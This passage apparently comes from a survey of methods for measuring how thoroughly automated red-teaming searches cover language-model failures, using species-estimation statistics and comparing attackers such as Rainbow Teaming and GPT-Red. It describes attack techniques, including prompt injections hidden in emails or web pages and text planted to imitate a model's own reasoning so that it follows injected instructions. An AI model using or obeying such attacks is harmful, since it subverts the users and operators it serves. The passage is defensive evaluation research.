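Counts of filled cells and groups describe only what a search has found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest but see only the ones they catch. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied ecologists' methods to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input is like a captured animal, and each program behaviour it triggers, such as the path it takes through the code, is like a species. In red-teaming, each successful attack could be an animal and each kind of failure a species.

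Suppose a search produces 200 successes of 60 kinds. It has seen 18 of these kinds once and nine of them twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

f₁ / n = 18 / 200 = 9 per cent

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of successes. The reasoning is simple. Remove one of the 200 successes at random and ask whether its kind appears among the other 199. The answer is no for exactly 18 of them, so a success had a 9 per cent chance of being new to the rest of the sample.

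The Chao1 estimator uses the same counts to estimate the total number of kinds:

S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 60 + 18² / (2 × 9) = 78

S is the number of kinds seen so far and f₂ is the number seen twice. If many kinds have appeared once and few have appeared twice, the search is still finding rare kinds for the first time, and there are probably more to find. On average, Chao1 gives a lower bound on the true number of kinds. Böhme notes that it is close to the true number only if the rarest kinds are about equally common. If some are far rarer than others, the sample contains almost no information about them.

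By these estimates, about 91 per cent of future successes would be of a known kind, but the search has found at most about 77 per cent of all kinds (60 of an estimated 78). The 18 missing kinds share the remaining 9 per cent of successes, so each would appear on average about once in 200 successes. A formula that Böhme gives for extending the sample predicts about 11 new kinds from another 200 successes. That would double the sample, and ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond that point.

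Neither figure is precise with 200 successes. Böhme cites a result that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is less than 1/n for n successes, so the typical error here is up to seven percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a formal guarantee that holds for any distribution and gives a margin of 36 points at 95 per cent confidence. Narrowing that margin to five points would require more than 10,000 successes.

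Böhme's example shows why the estimates are still useful. He ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the image-processing library libjpeg-turbo. The search was finding new paths much more slowly after 24 hours than after 12. The number of paths seen only once had fallen from 447 to 95 while the number of inputs had doubled, so the Good-Turing estimate fell from about seven in a million to less than one in a million. The expected wait for a new path rose from a minute and a half to about 15 minutes. The time since the last new path might have suggested that the search had sped up, because it was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and only 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark.

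### Errors in sorting the failures

To use these formulas, a tester has to decide which failures are of the same kind. Böhme points out that ecologists have this trouble too. In one study, experts shown two pictures of bumblebees could tell whether the bees were the same species only 60 per cent of the time. There is no natural boundary between kinds of attack on language models, and Shelar and Desell found that a small change in a similarity threshold can merge most of them.

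Judge errors particularly distort these estimates because an isolated false alarm often looks like a kind seen only once. Suppose ten of the 18 kinds seen once are mistakes by the judge. Removing them reduces the successes from 200 to 190 and the kinds from 60 to 50, with eight seen once. The estimated chance of a new kind then falls from 9 to about 4 per cent, and the estimated total number of kinds falls from 78 to about 54. Manually checking the kinds seen only once is therefore a good use of limited human time.

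Böhme's method also requires that the same input always produce the same behaviour, which a language model does not guarantee. He suggests treating any source of randomness as part of the input. For red-teaming, that would mean counting each prompt together with one sampled response.

An attack can belong to several kinds, for example if it combines role play with a cipher. The formulas above assume that each success has only one kind. Böhme describes a second model for overlapping kinds, which uses the number of kinds that appear in exactly one input and the number that appear in exactly two.

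### Why an adaptive search breaks the assumptions

Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that every success is an independent draw and that the chance of drawing each kind stays the same. Random combinations of tactics come close to meeting these assumptions, but the searches that learn from their results do not, because each result affects what they try next.

AFL keeps any input that triggers new behaviour and alters it to make more inputs, which raises the chance of reaching similar behaviour. Böhme calls this adaptive bias. In the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths until shortly before the six-hour mark, when it began to find many more. No estimate from the earlier data could have predicted this. Böhme's figures imply that the Chao1 estimate of the total, supposedly a lower bound, was about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end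 of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, fewer than the first estimate and more than the second.

Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with ten 100-hour runs on each, and found that they did become more accurate over time, as new discoveries became rarer. A fuzzer that finds nothing new eventually repeats the same random changes to the same stored inputs, so it behaves almost like one that doesn't adapt. Red-teaming may never reach that stage, because its runs are much shorter and a trained attacker changes with every update.

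The direction of the error depends on the search. An attacker rewarded only for success may repeat the same few attacks hundreds of times. If every kind of failure it finds appears more than once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be a new kind is zero. That may be right for this attacker, but the target may still have other weaknesses. A novelty bonus raises the estimate by discouraging repeats, which increases the number of kinds seen only once and can make the list of failures look endless.

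If a finished archive is a grid with one elite per cell, and each cell counts as a kind, every kind appears exactly once, so Good-Turing gives a 100 per cent chance that the next success will be new. Böhme excludes a similar case, a type of software tester that deliberately takes a new path with every input. To estimate how much remains to be found, a red-team tester would need the full log of successes, including those the archive rejected.

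Several researchers have proposed corrections for fuzzing. Böhme suggests predicting how many new behaviours the next part of a run will find, then using the prediction's error to adjust later predictions. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) analyses how the chance of finding a given error rises during a run and introduces two new classes of estimator. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that the earlier methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk.

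Good-Turing can also overestimate the remaining risk. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme developed an estimator whose median error was one-fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who stopped once the estimated risk fell below a set level would have wasted seven times as much time with Good-Turing as with the new estimator. The paper's title suggests that the error comes from dependence between behaviours. If three rare behaviours always occur together, one new input reveals all three, and a method that counts them separately can triple the estimated chance of a discovery. Red-team prompts with several style labels could cause the same error.

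Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues examine a simpler hypothesis, that adaptive bias is smallest when the number of behaviours seen once equals the number seen twice. If it is true, testers could easily tell when to trust an estimate. In the example above, the numbers were 18 and nine, so the tester would keep testing.

Red-teaming with a trained attacker allows a simpler remedy. The tester can stop training, draw a new sample of prompts from the fixed attacker, and apply the formulas only to that sample. The draws are then independent, and their probabilities stay fixed. However, the result describes only that version of the attacker, so it leaves out attacks that an earlier version produced but the final one no longer does.

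### Recent uses with language models

Most recent uses of these methods with language models study the models' outputs or knowledge rather than their failures under attack. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a single prompt can have. Repeated answers from a fixed model to the same prompt are independent draws, so they meet the methods' assumptions much better than the results of an adaptive search do.

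That paper divides the number of meanings seen by the estimated share of answers whose meaning is already known. For the 200 successes above, this gives 60 / 0.91, or about 66 kinds, compared with 78 from Chao1. The lower figure in effect assumes that the missing kinds are as common on average as the known ones, which is unlikely because common kinds tend to appear early. The paper also shows that, under a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, a sample of ten answers is expected to miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four.

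*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) compares several estimators, using an example in which 21 unseen meanings each have a probability of 1 per cent. It finds that Chao1 overshoots when used to predict how many new meanings a fixed number of further samples will reveal, because Chao1 estimates how many are missing in total. A red-team tester planning for another 200 successes could easily make this mistake by expecting to find all 18 missing kinds, when the forecast is about 11.

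*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) studies how many theorems language models know and draws on the same body of work, which includes an estimate of how many words Shakespeare knew. The equivalent question for red-teaming would be how many kinds of failure a given attacker could find in a given target. Answering it carefully would require a fixed attacker, a checked list of the kinds of failure and a large independent sample.

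### Why coverage and attack success are not failure rates

Developers and the public often want to know how frequently a model fails in ordinary use. Let u_c be the share of real prompts that fall in cell c, and q_c the share of those prompts on which the target fails. Then

failure rate in use = Σ u_c · q_c

This has the same form as the overall failure rate of a test set, except that the weights come from users. Archive coverage gives every cell the same weight, however rarely people use it, and shows only whether some prompt in the cell caused a failure, not how often prompts there do.

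For example, suppose model A fails in 40 of 100 cells. Those cells account for 40 per cent of real use, but A fails on only one in 10,000 ordinary prompts in them. Model B fails in a single cell that accounts for 5 per cent of use, but it fails on one in ten ordinary prompts there. A thorough search would find failures in 40 per cent of A's cells and 1 per cent of B's. Yet B fails on one in 200 real prompts, 125 times as often as A, which fails on one in 25,000.

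An attack success rate has a related problem, because the attacker chooses prompts to make the target fail. A better attacker raises the rate even if the model and its users stay the same. The Good-Turing estimate, 9 per cent in the example, is the chance that this attacker's next success will be of a new kind, not the rate at which the target fails. Böhme stresses that such estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. An attacker that writes only in English could have an estimate close to zero even if the target failed constantly in Swahili.

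Böhme's framework allows a fuzzer to draw its inputs as real users would, so that the results apply to real use. For a chatbot, this means sampling actual conversations. The sample has to be large, because even if 3,000 random prompts produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 0.1 per cent. Judge errors also become a bigger problem. If one response in 10,000 is unsafe and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real failure, so people have to review what the judge flags.

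Even an accurate estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use doesn't account for people who are trying to break it. They look for prompts that cause failures, and once one of them finds an attack that works, others can copy it. They could then cause a failure whenever they want, even if ordinary users would see it only once in a million prompts.

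## Whether the searches find failures that test sets miss

A search can fill its grid with failures and still find nothing that a fixed test set would have missed. The simplest check is to sort an existing test set into the same grid and compare the results. Stronger checks are to repair the target and search it again, to give several searches the same budget, or to use a simulator in which crashes can be identified without a judge.

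### Benchmark prompts in the search's own grid

Wang and colleagues sorted prompts from two public sets, AdvBench and SafetyDataset, into the same grid of 14 risks and 11 styles that they used for QDRT, their trained attackers. They did the same with versions of the prompts that PAIR had rewritten to make them more effective. The table shows the share of cells filled and the best prompt's score in each filled cell, averaged over those cells.

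| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 11%, 0.39 | 12%, 0.12 | 13%, 0.16 |
| Benchmarks rewritten by PAIR | 37%, 0.52 | 32%, 0.71 | 35%, 0.95 |
| QDRT | 96%, 0.69 | 98%, 0.62 | 98%, 0.86 |

The benchmark prompts filled at most 20 of the 154 cells, and most of those had low scores. Against Gemma, the best benchmark prompt in each filled cell scored only 0.12 on average, so a developer who ran only these sets would have seen few failures. QDRT filled about 130 more cells on each target.

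Most of the gaps are in styles missing from the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues print the strongest benchmark prompt for each style, but list none for seven of the 11: slang, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects. Those seven styles make up 98 cells. The other four (technical terms, role play, hypotheticals and plain requests) make up 56, and at least 36 of those were also empty, because the benchmarks filled at most 20 cells in the whole grid. PAIR's rewriting produced examples of four of the missing styles, but none of misspellings, historical scenarios or uncommon dialects.

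These benchmarks were easy to beat. Every AdvBench prompt is a command, so most of its style columns were bound to be empty. QDRT also had thousands of training steps to fill the grid and was rewarded for doing so. Xie and colleagues' set, which has 20 rewritings of every request, would probably fill far more of the grid, so a search that beat it would be better evidence that searches find failures test sets miss.

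Some of the filled cells may not contain real failures. The strongest printed QDRT attack filed under slang drew a plan to destroy an influencer's reputation and income, which most people would call harmful. The strongest one filed under technical terms is a rambling request with hardly any technical vocabulary. Llama Guard gave the response to that request a score of 0.998, but the printed part describes a workshop that teaches children creative and social-media skills.

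*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* proposes a measure that needs no grid and scores each failure by its distance from the search's starting prompts and from patterns in public benchmarks. This measures novelty directly, but like a novelty bonus, it can give a high score to new wording that exposes an old weakness.

### A frozen archive is another test set

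The archive a search produces can serve as a fixed test set for other models. Samvelyan and colleagues took three final Rainbow Teaming archives for each of four targets and ran the prompts in them unchanged on other models. They sampled four responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if Llama Guard flagged any of the responses.

| Archive found on | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
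|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, prompts succeeded half as often on a new model as on the one they were found on, but the results varied widely. Prompts found on Mistral succeeded 1 per cent of the time on Llama 2-chat, while a search aimed at Llama 2-chat itself reached 95 per cent. Both archives had a prompt in all 100 cells, so a developer who tested Llama 2-chat with the Mistral archive would have had a full grid but found almost no failures.

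The choice of archive also made a large difference for GPT-4o. Its failure rate was 12 per cent on the Mistral archive and 66 per cent on the Llama 3 archive, although neither search had queried GPT-4o.

Prompts found on safer models usually transferred better to other models. A likely reason is that Mistral complied with fairly direct requests, so the search against it could usually succeed without attacks that get around a refusal. Shared ancestry was a poor predictor of transfer. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, but prompts from its archive succeeded 93 per cent of the time on Mistral and 3 per cent on Llama 2-chat. Anyone who wants a fixed set of prompts for many models should probably build it from searches against the most resistant ones, and still run a new search on each important model.

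### Repairing the target and searching again

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use the archives to repair a model. Their 15 searches against Llama 2-chat 7B produced 1,500 prompts, and they set aside three archives, or 300 prompts. A larger Llama 2 model wrote safe refusals to the other 1,200, and they fine-tuned the target on those refusals. They then tested the fine-tuned model on the 300 held-out prompts and ran a new search against it.

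| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Held-out prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Final archive of a new search | 92% | 39% |

The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. The repair also seemed to help against a different attacker, PAIR. Samvelyan and colleagues report that PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14 per cent to zero, although their earlier results give 14 as a count of successful prompts, not a percentage.

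The almost complete repair on held-out prompts may not extend to other attacks, because the held-out prompts were very similar to the training prompts. All 15 archives were made with the same attacker, instructions, grid and target. Each held-out prompt shared its risk and style labels with 12 training prompts, and repeated runs of Rainbow Teaming tend to find similar attacks. The model could therefore do well by learning to recognise the kind of prompt this search usually produces.

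The held-out prompts were also attacks that had worked on the old model, and they stayed the same after the repair fixed those weaknesses. The new search could adapt to the repaired model by trying attacks and building on whatever still worked.

Part of the gap between 0.3 and 39 per cent comes from the number of attempts. Each held-out prompt was a single attempt, while a search makes hundreds in every cell and keeps the best. Suppose the repaired model fails on one prompt in 300 in every cell. A search that made 240 independent attempts per cell would then find a failure in about 55 per cent of cells. The 39 per cent therefore doesn't prove that the new search found kinds of failure that the held-out prompts had missed. Showing that would require comparing its successes with the training prompts. The new search is still the better guide for a developer who wants to know what a persistent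 attacker could achieve, because the held-out prompts didn't show that so many cells could be broken.

OpenAI has since run a similar test on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In each training episode, the attacker receives a goal, one place it may edit, and a tool for testing drafts on the target model. It earns a reward if its final attack works and obeys the rules. The target models train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting attacks and for finishing their original task.

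OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ranked sets of attacks by success rate, trained the model on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task and all of agentic coding. This is a harder test than holding out archives from the same search, and the results were worse. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks, depending on the held-out set.

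Wallace and colleagues reran a fixed set of attacks that people had written for a public competition in 2025, and none of them worked on GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks in the same competition's scenarios, it succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of attempts. The held-out automated attacks still exposed many failures, even though the fixed set suggested that the problem was solved. This contrast is the most direct evidence from a recent model that an automated attacker can find failures that a fixed set misses, though grading errors may account for some of them. The human attacks were also at a disadvantage because their writers had aimed them at earlier models.

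GPT-Red also found a type of attack that was new at the time. The attack uses text that looks like the target's own private reasoning, and the target then follows the planted instructions as if it had generated them itself. Another research group discovered the technique independently. GPT-5.1 had received substantial training against prompt injections but resisted only 5.2 per cent of these attacks in OpenAI's test, so its training had missed this region of failures. GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9 per cent.

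### Comparisons with people

Wallace and colleagues used the same competition to compare models with human testers. They removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one to use against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when limited to a single attempt. Its success rate rose when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

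The comparison does not establish that GPT-Red is the better tester overall. The scenarios were fixed, and Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has not found. They also compare average success rates, which do not show whether GPT-Red succeeded in the same scenarios as the people plus some others, or in a largely different set.

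*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two reasons why it is hard to compare people fairly with automated methods. Open competitions attract many beginners, so the average entrant is a poor measure of what a skilled person can do. Human and automated attempts also take different amounts of time. An automated method may need orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still find more failures per hour, so the person would do better if both had the same number of attempts but worse if both had the same amount of time.

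*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the success rates of automated and manual approaches on each challenge in a set of red-teaming exercises. Automated approaches did better on most challenges, especially those that rewarded systematic exploration or pattern matching. Manual work sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning. This suggests that people and programs find partly different failures, although success rates for each challenge don't show whether the attacks were different.

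### Search methods on equal budgets

Budgets are easier to match when both sides are programs. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent on ten held-out tasks, each requiring the attacker to make the agent leak data. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times and compared how often the two had succeeded after generating the same amount of text. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones.

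GPT-Red has no archive and no novelty bonus, so its results provide little evidence about those methods. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. They gave each method two hours on each of 18 combinations of language model and application, and averaged the results over six runs. The applications were chatbots that receive malicious requests, in-car navigation assistants, and assistants that control functions such as windows and heating.

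Every method in the study describes a test by features of its content, style and deliberate errors, and a language model turns the features into a prompt. STELLAR, the plain guided search, evolves the features to produce as many failures as possible. Two diversified versions also reward distance from an archive of earlier failures, and periodically replace tests that caused no failure. One version picks the replacements at random, while the other generates several candidates and takes the one furthest from the archive. To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters and calculated the share of clusters that each method reached.

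The table averages their results for the six chatbots.

| Method | Failures found in two hours | Failure clusters reached |
|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% |
| Diversified, random replacement | 115 | 60% |
| Diversified, furthest replacement | 120 | 58% |
| Systematic combinations of features | 83 | 61% |
| Random combinations of features | 77 | 65% |

The diversified searches found just over half as many failures as STELLAR but reached more kinds of failure. Random sampling, which found the fewest failures, reached the most kinds. Over all five systems, random sampling and the better diversified search tied at 78 per cent coverage, compared with 72 per cent for STELLAR. That diversified search did slightly better than random sampling on the two navigation systems (86 against 82 per cent on one, 99 against 94 on the other).

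This seriously challenges the claim that a guided search finds kinds of failure that simpler methods miss. The random method drew from the same carefully designed lists of features, so it amounts to generating from a taxonomy without feedback. Here the lists seem to have provided most of the variety, and the search mainly provided more examples of each kind. Those examples are useful for repairing a model, but they do not extend the test to new kinds of failure.

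The contrast was especially sharp for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. STELLAR found an average of 155 failures covering 25 per cent of the clusters, while random sampling found 21 failures covering 54 per cent. The better diversified search covered 42 per cent. If both STELLAR and random sampling were scored against the same clusters, as the comparison implies, at least 29 per cent of all clusters were reached by random sampling but missed by STELLAR in an average run.

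The study's main weakness is its measurement. The automatic judge for the chatbots had an F-score of 0.79 against human labels, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that other clustering thresholds could change the results. Two hours may also be too short for a guided search to find failures that random sampling would almost never hit.

The choice of attacker can matter as much as the search method. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) examined systems in which a model helps to attack itself, and found that the model could explain accurately why an attack had failed but often refused to use that explanation to write a stronger one. A target can therefore look robust partly because the attacker refused to write stronger attacks. Search methods can be compared fairly only if they use the same attacker,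 and even then they may all miss a failure because that attacker refuses to write the attack that would expose it.

Overlap between searches would be more informative than the number of failures each one finds, because it indicates how many both have missed. Suppose two independent searches each find 50 failures. If 45 are the same, a standard estimate of how many failures exist is 50 × 50 / 45, or about 56. If only five are the same, the estimate is 500. Real searches often share an attacker or a judge, which makes them more likely to find the same failures, so the estimate will usually be too low.

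### Simulators and planted failures

In a simulator, a program can check directly whether a car has hit something, so the result doesn't depend on a judge that could be wrong. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of check to test CureFuzz, a novelty-seeking search, on trained controllers for cars, aircraft and simulated robots. CureFuzz makes small changes to a starting scenario, such as moving other cars, and runs the controller to see whether it causes a crash.

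CureFuzz measures novelty by training a small neural network to predict the output of another, fixed network for every state the controller passes through. The predictions become accurate for familiar states, so a large error marks a state as new. The search favours scenarios that are novel, where the controller performs badly, or where a tiny change leads to a very different outcome.

He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with two earlier methods, MDPFuzz and G-Model, over 12 hours and five runs each. They divided each dimension of the scenario space into ten intervals and counted two crashes as distinct if they fell in different cells of the resulting grid. The table gives total crashes, then distinct ones.

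| Controller | CureFuzz | MDPFuzz | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reinforcement learning | 295, 30 | 120, 18 | 158, 12 |
| Car, imitation of an expert | 181, 28 | 86, 14 | 113, 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 268, 14 | 183, 9 | 138, 6 |
| Agents that move as a team | 85, 85 | 52, 52 | 185, 156 |

CureFuzz found the most distinct crashes on three of the four controllers, which is good evidence that seeking novelty can expose more kinds of failure when no judge is involved. However, the size of its advantage depends on how finely the grid is divided. For the car trained by reinforcement learning, CureFuzz found 10 distinct crashes and MDPFuzz found nine when He and colleagues used five intervals per dimension. With 100 intervals, CureFuzz found 89 and MDPFuzz found 30.

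For the exception, the agents that move as a team, He and colleagues also plotted where the two searches found crashes, which is rarely shown. G-Model's crashes were mostly around the edges of the map, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. G-Model still found more crashes and more distinct ones, but each search explored an area that the other had partly missed, and He and colleagues suggest combining the two.

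After the controllers were repaired using the crashes CureFuzz had found, a repeat search found 73 per cent fewer faults. As with Rainbow Teaming, the repair helped a great deal, but a new search could still find failures.

These counts don't show what share of all possible crashes a search found, because nobody knows the total. In a fifth test, with a walking robot, CureFuzz found 658 crashes but covered only 0.42 per cent of the possible terrain. A tester could list every failure only in a much smaller simulator, where running every scenario is practical.

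*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies quality-diversity search to the starting conditions of a simulation. It points out that a plain pass or fail gives the search too little information, because it does not show which of two passing scenarios came closer to failure. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to predict which scenarios will fail, so that the search can use its limited simulator runs on those. It first excludes exact repeats of known failures, then checks whether the remaining failures are different behaviours or small variations on the same one. Red-teaming studies of language models could adopt the same two steps.

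For a language model, the closest equivalent to a full list of failures would be a set of planted ones. A researcher could train a model to fail under, say, 40 conditions, such as a particular risk combined with a particular style, and give the model to a tester who doesn't know them. If the tester's search found 30, it would have recovered 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 60 to 86 per cent. The result would apply to natural failures only if the planted ones were about as hard to find. It is still unknown how well diversity-driven searches would do on such a test, and this is the largest gap in the evidence for them.

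### What developers report

*Organization Matters*, a 2025 interview study, found that 11 of 15 professional red-teamers had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the tools available to them. One objection was that recognising harmful content often takes human judgement.

Researchers, most of them at Meta, developed Rainbow Teaming and tested it on the company's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Their paper describes experiments on finished models and leaves the method's use during model development to future work. It is therefore evidence that the method can repair a Llama model, but not that Meta used it to train Llama 3.

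Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI uses automated attackers much more extensively. It has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every main model since GPT-5.2, and it also uses GPT-Red in evaluation. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

GPT-Red gets its variety from training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against a single defender, the attackers often collapsed to a narrow class of strategies. They found that using many defenders encouraged the attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In an early run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned several strategies. They judged the final attacker to be highly diverse by reading its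 attacks, not by measuring coverage.

GPT-Red has also had less training on multi-turn conversations, images and requests for harmful content. The archive methods focus mainly on harmful requests, so OpenAI's results are weakest where a comparison with those methods would be most useful.
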